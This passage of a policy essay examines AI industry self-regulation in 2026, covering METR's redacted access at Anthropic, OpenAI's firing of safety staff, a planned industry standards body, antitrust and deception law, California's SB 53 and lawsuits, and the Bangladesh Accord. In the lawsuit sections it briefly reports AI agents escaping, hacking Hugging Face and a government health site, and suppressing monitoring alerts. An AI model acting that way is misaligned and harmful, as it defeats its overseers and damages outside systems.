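Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. An ordinary press release would call all of them "independent evaluators", whether or not they need permission to publish.

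Three weeks after the announcement, METR published findings based on about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its best guess was that AI itself was the main reason. The finding was inconvenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had been calling for a slowdown.

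But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could cut any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had described in October. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would help other laboratories move faster. But a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, though not what it is.

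METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has no power to overrule Anthropic on this.

No other body seems to have used the review either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An evaluator would be in a stronger position reporting to a body with power over management than reporting to management and the public.

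Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many ties to the people it evaluates. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant generally couldn't audit people they had lived with or dated.

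Gyges is right about authority. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them with the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. The objection about independence is harder to assess. METR has published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which suggests that friendship hasn't stopped it from publishing criticism. Shared friends and assumptions could still affect which dangers the evaluators take seriously, and their published criticism wouldn't reveal that.

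Finding evaluators without existing ties would be difficult, since few people can judge a frontier model and many of them know one another. Each additional evaluator with deep access also gives attackers another target. METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These are good reasons to limit the number of evaluators, but they don't explain why the company should choose them.

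### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns much of what matters from the staff, which is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers caused such concern.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

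Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the messages and the policy. The accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because a company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee could break them while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. OpenAI did not stop working with METR altogether, or at least did not block work already under way. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

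Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining safety staff now have a reason to hesitate before telling METR something awkward. They could speak more freely if OpenAI and METR agreed in writing beforehand on what employees may share. Anthropic has told its staff to treat the METR team as they would colleagues working on the same risks. That instruction is clearer, but nobody outside the company has seen how Anthropic would handle a leak.

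Written rules may not be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned the same week as the dismissals and argued that the companies had to change their culture as well as their rules. thezvi agreed in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reasoning that determined people can game any rule.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

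In a July essay, Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most powerful systems before release. The money would "likely mostly come from industry", because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive, according to the essay as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after that call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

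On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead with the plan without government oversight, hoping to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in a Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Five days after The Information's story, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

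The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify outside auditors. The working group has not settled who could join, whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that already does some testing. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though 李 notes that the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The companies say they modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but no enforcement powers have emerged, so the resemblance is so far mostly in name.

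None of the three companies appears to have announced the Authority's launch as of early December 2026. In September, OpenAI confirmed only that the companies were working on a body, and the reported target date has not yet passed. Descriptions of the Authority as already operating are premature.

The main argument for it is speed. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and the companies already employ many of the people who understand the models. Some members of the working group doubt that the Commerce Department's center has the resources for the testing now needed. Shared standards would also fix a weakness in the current reviews, in which evaluators judge each company largely against thresholds the company wrote. A common rule on reporting incidents would let outsiders compare companies, which now describe incidents in their own words. Altman told a conference in September that the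 companies wanted to coordinate so that they had "enough time to do this safely".

Certifying auditors could also help if every company paid into one fund and the Authority assigned the auditors, because no company could then reward a lenient one. Preventing such rewards was a central feature of the Gujarat scheme, but there the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and they had no interest in clean reports. A pool run by the companies would reduce each company's influence over its own auditor but leave the industry with influence over all of them. If the three founders all preferred undemanding auditors, they could certify undemanding ones.

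The list of possible scientific advisers shows how small the field is. It includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR and was one of the reviewers of Anthropic's report, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's center. The working group has not approached everyone on the list, and it is possible that neither will take part. If Barnes did, the head of an evaluator would be advising the body that certifies evaluators.

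Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies setting them. Cohere competes with all three, so his charge is as self-interested as the plan. Still, a testing standard that costs $20 million to meet is a minor expense for Google and perhaps an impossible one for a start-up. Rules can shut out competitors even when the people writing them care about safety.

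According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum worried that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already has three of the same founders and some of the same aims.

### The antitrust problem

American courts have dealt with both safety standards and self-regulators, and two Supreme Court cases show what the Authority would face.

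In the early 1980s a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires wanted approval in the National Electrical Code, a private fire-safety standard that many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the tubing, which lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law merely because governments adopted the code. The companies had argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, but that argument did not excuse packing the meeting with people who stood to gain from the result. If a few AI companies wrote a standard that their competitors couldn't meet, they could expect a similar lawsuit.

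In the other case, the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a securities dealer in Dallas and refused to explain why. In 1963 the Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the federal regulator had no power to review what the exchange had done. A self-regulator has more freedom to exclude a company when a public body can correct its mistakes.

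By giving up federal oversight, the three companies may therefore have made enforcement legally riskier. Publishing voluntary test methods would be fairly safe, especially if anyone could help write them. A 2004 law limits the damages that courts can impose on standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not on the companies taking part. Fining a member, or persuading customers to avoid a non-member, would be much riskier. Without a supervisor, the Authority could be tempted to settle for standards that are unlikely to provoke lawsuits but would have little effect.

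### What stands behind FINRA and INPO

FINRA's power to fine and expel brokers comes from Congress. A 1938 law allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for most of the business. A broker therefore can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public, whereas the chemical companies in Responsible Care could leave whenever they liked.

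The SEC also supervises FINRA by approving most of its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals against its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Brokers' fees fund FINRA, as AI companies would fund the Authority, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

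Legal backing doesn't make inspectors good at their job. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly and missed the fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Hassabis has a point that inspectors need expertise as well as legal powers.

The nuclear industry's self-regulator has much less formal power. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each American nuclear plant roughly every two years and rate how well it is run. INPO can't issue fines. It keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the chief executives of the other utilities, who know that an accident at one plant could close all the others.

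INPO criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board how badly management had performed, and the company's top executives left in 1988. The industry's criticism had its greatest effect after a regulator had shown that it would close a plant. Insurance adds another incentive. Federal rules require plant owners to carry it, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a bad rating costs money even if the regulator does nothing.

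INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed. Acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

| | FINRA | INPO | METR at Anthropic | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Means giving up most of the business | Possible, but costly | Anthropic can end the access | No membership rules yet |
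| Funding | Member firms | Member utilities | Donors, with access and free model use from companies | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
| Who sees findings | The public sees most penalties | Mainly the utilities | The public, after redactions | Undecided |
| Who acts on them | FINRA, under the SEC | Other utilities, the insurer and the regulator | Anthropic | Undecided |

INPO's secrecy probably helps, because engineers speak more openly when their words won't be published, and the people who read the findings have the means and the motive to act on them. It would look like safety-washing if publication were the only test. METR's work at Anthropic is more public, but METR has much less power to make the company act on its findings. AI companies that ask for confidentiality should therefore be able to name someone who will read the findings and can act on them.

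The AI industry has some of what made INPO possible, including a shared reputation and engineers who could find faults in one another's systems. It lacks a regulator that can shut something down or an insurer that charges more after a bad report. An industry body could gain some of that power if large customers such as banks and governments refused to buy models without a certificate, but no one has announced such a plan.

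On 10 November 2026 the Australian government said it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. The plan has no draft law, start date or definition of which companies it covers. If it becomes law, a company operating in Australia could no longer simply refuse an evaluator. But if the drafters let companies choose and pay their own evaluators, they will recreate the system Gujarat had before the experiment, where the board could impose penalties but auditors rarely gave it grounds to.

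## When a public promise can be enforced

Australia's plan would create a new duty, but existing laws sometimes let a court hold a company to its voluntary statements. Whether a court will do so depends mostly on how specific the statement was and whether anyone has the right to sue over it.

### The test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

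A company can argue that its statement was puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary people don't rely on it. For example, a customer would not win a lawsuit over a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world.

Suppose an AI company's website says, "We are deeply committed to developing AI safely", and the company's agents then break into a hospital's computers. The sentence is a representation, but it is hard to say which fact it misstates, because commitment is an attitude and "safely" has no agreed threshold. It gives a reasonable customer nothing to check, so it probably didn't affect anyone's choice of product. The company would argue that the sentence is puffery and would probably win.

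Suppose the website says, "Independent experts test every model for at least 30 days before release", but the experts had only five days with the newest model. The claim is about the company's own conduct, and its emails with the testers would show that it was false. A reasonable customer would take the number literally. A hospital choosing between two models might well pick the one with a month of outside testing, and the FTC would presume that the claim mattered to customers because it is express. The agency would have a strong case even if the model never harmed anyone.

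The second company runs the greater legal risk, even though it may have done more for safety than the first, which might have had no outside testing at all. Because vague pledges are harder to enforce, a lawyer who reviews a draft has good reason to change "30 days" to "appropriate testing". When several companies' lawyers review the same draft, the most cautious of them can set the wording. Phrases such as the White House accord's "robust internal controls" are about as hard to enforce as the sentence on the first company's website.

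Courts have applied the same reasoning to codes of conduct. Shareholders sued the American health insurer Cigna after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. They pointed out that its code of ethics had stressed integrity and compliance with the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against them and called the code's statements "a textbook example of puffery".

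Courts generally treat a broken promise as a false statement only if the company never meant to keep it, which is hard to prove. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, after which the old wording misleads nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced the changes to their pause policies, so a deception case would have to concern what customers believed before then.

The FTC's remedies are also slow. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against further ones and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its voluntary privacy promises to users and accepted such an order. Eight years later, it paid $5 billion for violating the order.

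### Speech about a company's own conduct

Companies announce safety pledges at summits, in open letters and on podcasts, and rarely in advertisements. This lets them say that they are taking part in a public debate. American constitutional law strongly protects speech in public debate, even when parts of it are wrong, but does not protect false commercial speech.

The leading case on when a public promise can be enforced is Kasky v. Nike. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and low pay at the Asian factories that made its products. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying among other things that the factories followed local laws on pay and hours. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued in 1998 under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Two lower courts rejected his claims because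 they saw Nike's statements as part of a public debate.

In May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts' rulings for Nike by four votes to three. The majority considered who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike was a shoe seller making factual claims about its own business to its customers, including university athletic departments. The majority held that such statements are commercial speech, even in a letter to an editor, so the state can punish them if they are false or misleading. The court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling. Nike settled that September by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

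Under this decision, an AI company that tells a press conference how it monitors its agents may be making a commercial statement, but its opinion on whether Congress should pass a law is still political speech. A joint pledge often mixes the two, and only the factual part is exposed to liability.

The dissenting judges objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked a lawsuit for answering. Nike did withhold its next corporate responsibility report and did not publish another until 2005, though that one named the factories in its supply chain. If AI companies reacted the same way, outsiders would have much less to judge them by, because Wang and colleagues scored them almost entirely on documents the companies chose to publish.

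In 2004 California voters narrowed the law so that a private person can sue for unfair competition only if they have lost money or property. Kasky had not needed to show such a loss. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent staff time responding to the practice it complains about, so campaign groups can still sue on that basis. The attorney general has never had to show a loss.

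Investors have a separate protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first AI-washing cases, against two small investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, had told clients from 2019 to 2023 that it used their data to improve its AI's predictions of which companies would do well. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had built no such algorithm, but kept making the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and the other firm, Global Predictions, paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The cases were easy because the claims were specific. The SEC would have had little basis for a case if Delphia had only called itself "committed to innovation".

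The FTC's test and securities law both protect people deciding what to do with their money. Neither covers a voter's decision to stop asking for regulation after reading a safety pledge, even though the voter may have been misled just as badly. This gap matters because voters and legislators are often the main audience for a joint announcement.

### Laws that hold companies to their own plans

California has tried to close part of the gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect at the start of 2026. It applies in full to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow that framework. According to the bill's findings, the major developers had already started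 publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough.

SB 53 removes several obstacles that the state would face under deception law. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the state does not have to find a customer who might have relied on the framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company follows its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

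The company still writes the rules, including its own thresholds, and it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So here too, a specific framework is riskier for the company than a vague one. The law limits vagueness by listing ten subjects that a framework must address, including the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights, but a company can address a subject without promising much.

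In September 2026, OpenAI was accused of violating California's AI safety law. It had published its framework for complying with the law in May. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under this framework, OpenAI will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, biological, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents that OpenAI published with its next three major releases. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but added that they then have to follow them.

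OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and said the newer document explains how those practices meet legal requirements. This defence is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. A court could settle the matter largely by comparing the two documents, without deciding how dangerous the models are. But if it found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

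An analysis for the California Assembly lists the changes that weakened the bill, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The last change mattered within months. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the state said it did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the definition of a reportable incident and how to require independent verification of the frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

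SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers, but only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who took a concern to METR could not rely on this protection for that conversation, whichever account of the October dismissals is right.

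*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, makes the best case for California's SB 53. It argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to fix detailed rules, so the state should let companies design their safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and use what it learns to write better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The argument is sensible, though one of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. So far, however, California has relied more on trust than on verification. Under SB 53, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't provide for inspectors, and the attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under it by early December 2026.

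Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Companies that sign can cite the code as evidence that they comply, while those that refuse must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the Act, which is the main difference from an ordinary pledge.

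Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only four months old, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The code lets each company define its own risk tiers, so the Commission will have to decide how lenient those definitions can be before they breach the law.

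The code has already affected what companies promise. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider, and the same four appear in OpenAI's May 2026 framework. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier, but harmful manipulation returned in the 2026 framework, which the law required.

### The actions against AI companies

On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and could formally demand information from the companies, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026). It has given few details and has not said whether it found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,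 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

The investigation may or may not depend on safety promises. The FTC would need a misleading statement or omission to call a practice deceptive, but it can call a practice unfair without one if the practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The newsletter AI Central reports, without giving a source, that the probe concerns disclosure as well as containment and that the agency plans to question METR too.

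California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, relies partly on safety promises. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

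Under the FTC's test, "constant oversight" is much easier to challenge than "appropriate safeguards", a phrase the complaint also uses for OpenAI's assurances. Whether someone was watching is a factual question, and OpenAI has admitted to gaps in its monitoring. The outcome may depend on exactly what OpenAI said, when, and about which tests.

The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first alleges misleading statements under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute that Kasky used. The second alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large, and it would stand even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Neither claim is under SB 53, probably because that law's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,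 or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about ordinary security.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Because courts can count many violations, the total can be large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

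No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Bonta is now using some of those reports against it, citing OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Disclosure after an incident can therefore help the case against a company. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material, which would be harder to allege against a company that had disclosed more.

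Four non-profits went further the week before, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says the companies "have been frank" about the danger. It quotes their warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly and Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The plaintiffs argue that companies that believe this must not carry on. If the argument succeeds, executives will have a reason to stop giving such warnings in public, much as Nike stopped publishing its report.

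Deception law fits the suits over chatbots more easily than it fits joint pledges, which are further from any product that people use. The Florida Attorney General, for example, alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

### A contract with someone who can sue

Companies can also bind themselves by contract. The best-known example followed the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, on 24 April 2013. The building housed several clothing factories, and its collapse killed at least 1,134 people. Auditors had visited some of the factories to check working conditions, but nobody had asked them to examine the building's structure.

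Within weeks, European brands including H&M, Inditex and Primark signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. Large North American companies, led by Walmart and Gap, declined to join. They objected mainly to the legal liability and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that July.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 | 29 at most |
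| Governance | Brands and unions in equal numbers, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Company representatives and outside directors, with no union as a party |
| Who could enforce the promises | Unions, through binding arbitration | The Alliance itself |
| Factories | About 1,600 | Roughly 650 by the end |
| Repairs done by the end of 2018 | About 90% | 93% |
| Factories cut off in about five years | About 100 | Nearly 180 |

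Under the Accord, engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards and published the results for each one. If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory brand had to stop buying from it. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, through better prices, loans or other means. A union that thought a brand had failed to meet its obligations could take the dispute to the steering committee and then to arbitration, and a national court could enforce the arbitrators' award.

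The unions used arbitration twice, both times in 2016, when they brought claims against two brands before the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands, whose names are still secret, had neither made their suppliers repair hazards on time nor helped to pay for the work. The tribunal rejected the brands' request to dismiss the claims. One brand settled in December 2017 on undisclosed terms. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a fund to support workers. The repair money came to about $13,000 per factory at most, while repairs to one building could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

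The Accord's terms were plainly stronger, yet the two groups reported similar results, and the Alliance cut off a much larger share of its factories. The Alliance also took part in one of the few randomised experiments on how buyers enforce safety rules. Laura Boudreau of Columbia University worked with it at 84 supplier factories, where it enforced a Bangladeshi law that requires safety committees of workers and managers. Enforcement began at some factories before the others. Compliance improved, as did some measures of safety, with no sign of lost productivity.

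Some of the similarity has causes outside the Alliance's own design. The two groups used nearly the same building standards and shared several hundred factories, where the Alliance benefited from repairs that the Accord's members were demanding. They also worked under the same publicity, which made it hard for the Alliance to risk another building collapse while the Accord published inspection reports on nearby factories.

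The Accord and the Alliance also produced their own repair figures, and a 2016 study by the Worker Rights Consortium and other campaign groups gave reason to doubt the Alliance's. The study covered 107 factories that the Alliance rated "on track" and that the Accord had also inspected. According to the Accord's published reports, 62% still lacked adequate fire exits and 47% had major unrepaired structural problems. The campaigners had helped to bring about the Accord and wanted it to look better than the Alliance, but they could make the comparison only because the Accord published its findings.

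Binding terms probably mattered less for the number of repairs than supporters of the Accord hoped, at least while both groups were working side by side. They mattered more when a brand fell behind, because a union could act without waiting for the brand's competitors to complain. Publication also mattered, but a voluntary group could have offered that without accepting arbitration.

A joint AI pledge lacks the counterparty that made the Accord a contract. The US government gave the six companies nothing in return for signing and has no right to sue them if they stop complying. METR has an agreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic can end METR's access. A contract closer to the Accord would give an evaluator or a group of customers the right to take a company to arbitration for cancelling an audit or releasing a model early. Hiring arbitrators would cost little compared with the companies'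 other spending, so expense would be a poor reason to refuse.

### When courts accept the structure as proof

Courts can also give a weak safety programme more weight as a legal defence than it deserves. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, found this in American employment law. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. The laws did not say clearly what compliance required, and personnel managers and lawyers encouraged employers to believe that these structures would protect them in court, though at first this was mostly a guess.

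Edelman and her colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges mentioned employers' policies and procedures more often, then treated them as relevant, and increasingly deferred to them. A judge who deferred took the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. An employer could therefore benefit from a complaints procedure that employees were afraid to use, and employers' guess about how to comply became part of the law.

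The study covers only disputes that reached a written opinion, and it ended in 1999. But the conditions are similar in AI. Nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of a company training a frontier model, so a judge will look at what responsible companies usually do. The companies are now defining that practice through their frameworks, the accord's four layers and the planned Standards Authority. After the next serious incident, a company's lawyers could point to its internal team, its auditor and its board committee, and a judge without technical expertise might find that persuasive.

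Two cases from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, show how courts could treat failures of board oversight. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors proceed because the board had no committee and no regular process for overseeing food safety. That ruling gives every board a reason to create a committee, which can shield directors legally even if it doesn't do its work. Later the same year, a lower court let a suit proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company that did have a system of oversight. The shareholders alleged that the directors saw reports showing that the company was misstating its trial results but did nothing.

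The Clovis decision depended on what the directors had been told. At an AI company, the equivalent evidence would be the auditor's reports to the board committee. The White House accord doesn't require a company to publish these reports, but a court can usually order the company to produce them in a lawsuit.

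## Whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation

Joint announcements can also affect whether new laws get written. When companies restrain themselves a little, fewer people may press the government to restrain them more, an effect researchers call pre-emption. (American lawyers use the same word for federal law overriding state law.) It is uncertain whether pre-emption happens and whether it harms the public, though critics of AI pledges often assume both.

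### A bargain that can benefit both sides

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models pre-emption as a game between polluting companies and consumers who dislike the pollution. The companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the government sets a rule that reflects the pressure from each.

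Suppose a law would be worth 100 to a consumer group, but organising and lobbying for it would cost 30, leaving a net gain of 70. If the companies voluntarily do something worth 70 to the group, it has no reason to lobby. If obeying the law would cost the companies 100 and resisting it another 10, a voluntary programme that costs 70 also saves them 40.

In this example the group ends up exactly as well off as if it had lobbied. Maxwell and colleagues show that voluntary action can leave it better off. Once the industry has cleaned up, the group has less to gain from lobbying, so it would spend less on it. Yet the voluntary and legally required cuts together would exceed what the law alone would have achieved. If the group could now expect 103 at a cost of 25, the companies would have to offer 78 to keep it from lobbying. This result holds as long as one side's lobbying has little effect on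 how well the other side's lobbying works.

Voluntary action leaves consumers better off only in comparison with lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues also show that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society. Each consumer pays for their own lobbying but shares the benefit with everyone else, so consumers lobby too little. Companies have this problem too, but less severely because there are only a few of them. Voluntary action can move the outcome closer to what is best for society or further from it.

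If organising cost the public more than 100, it would never lobby and the companies could safely do nothing. As that cost falls, the companies have to offer more, until fighting the law may become cheaper than preventing it with voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warned that public funding for consumer advocates could backfire. They also favoured letting competitors agree on voluntary cuts, because a company that acts alone bears the whole cost while its competitors also escape the law. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver rests on similar reasoning.

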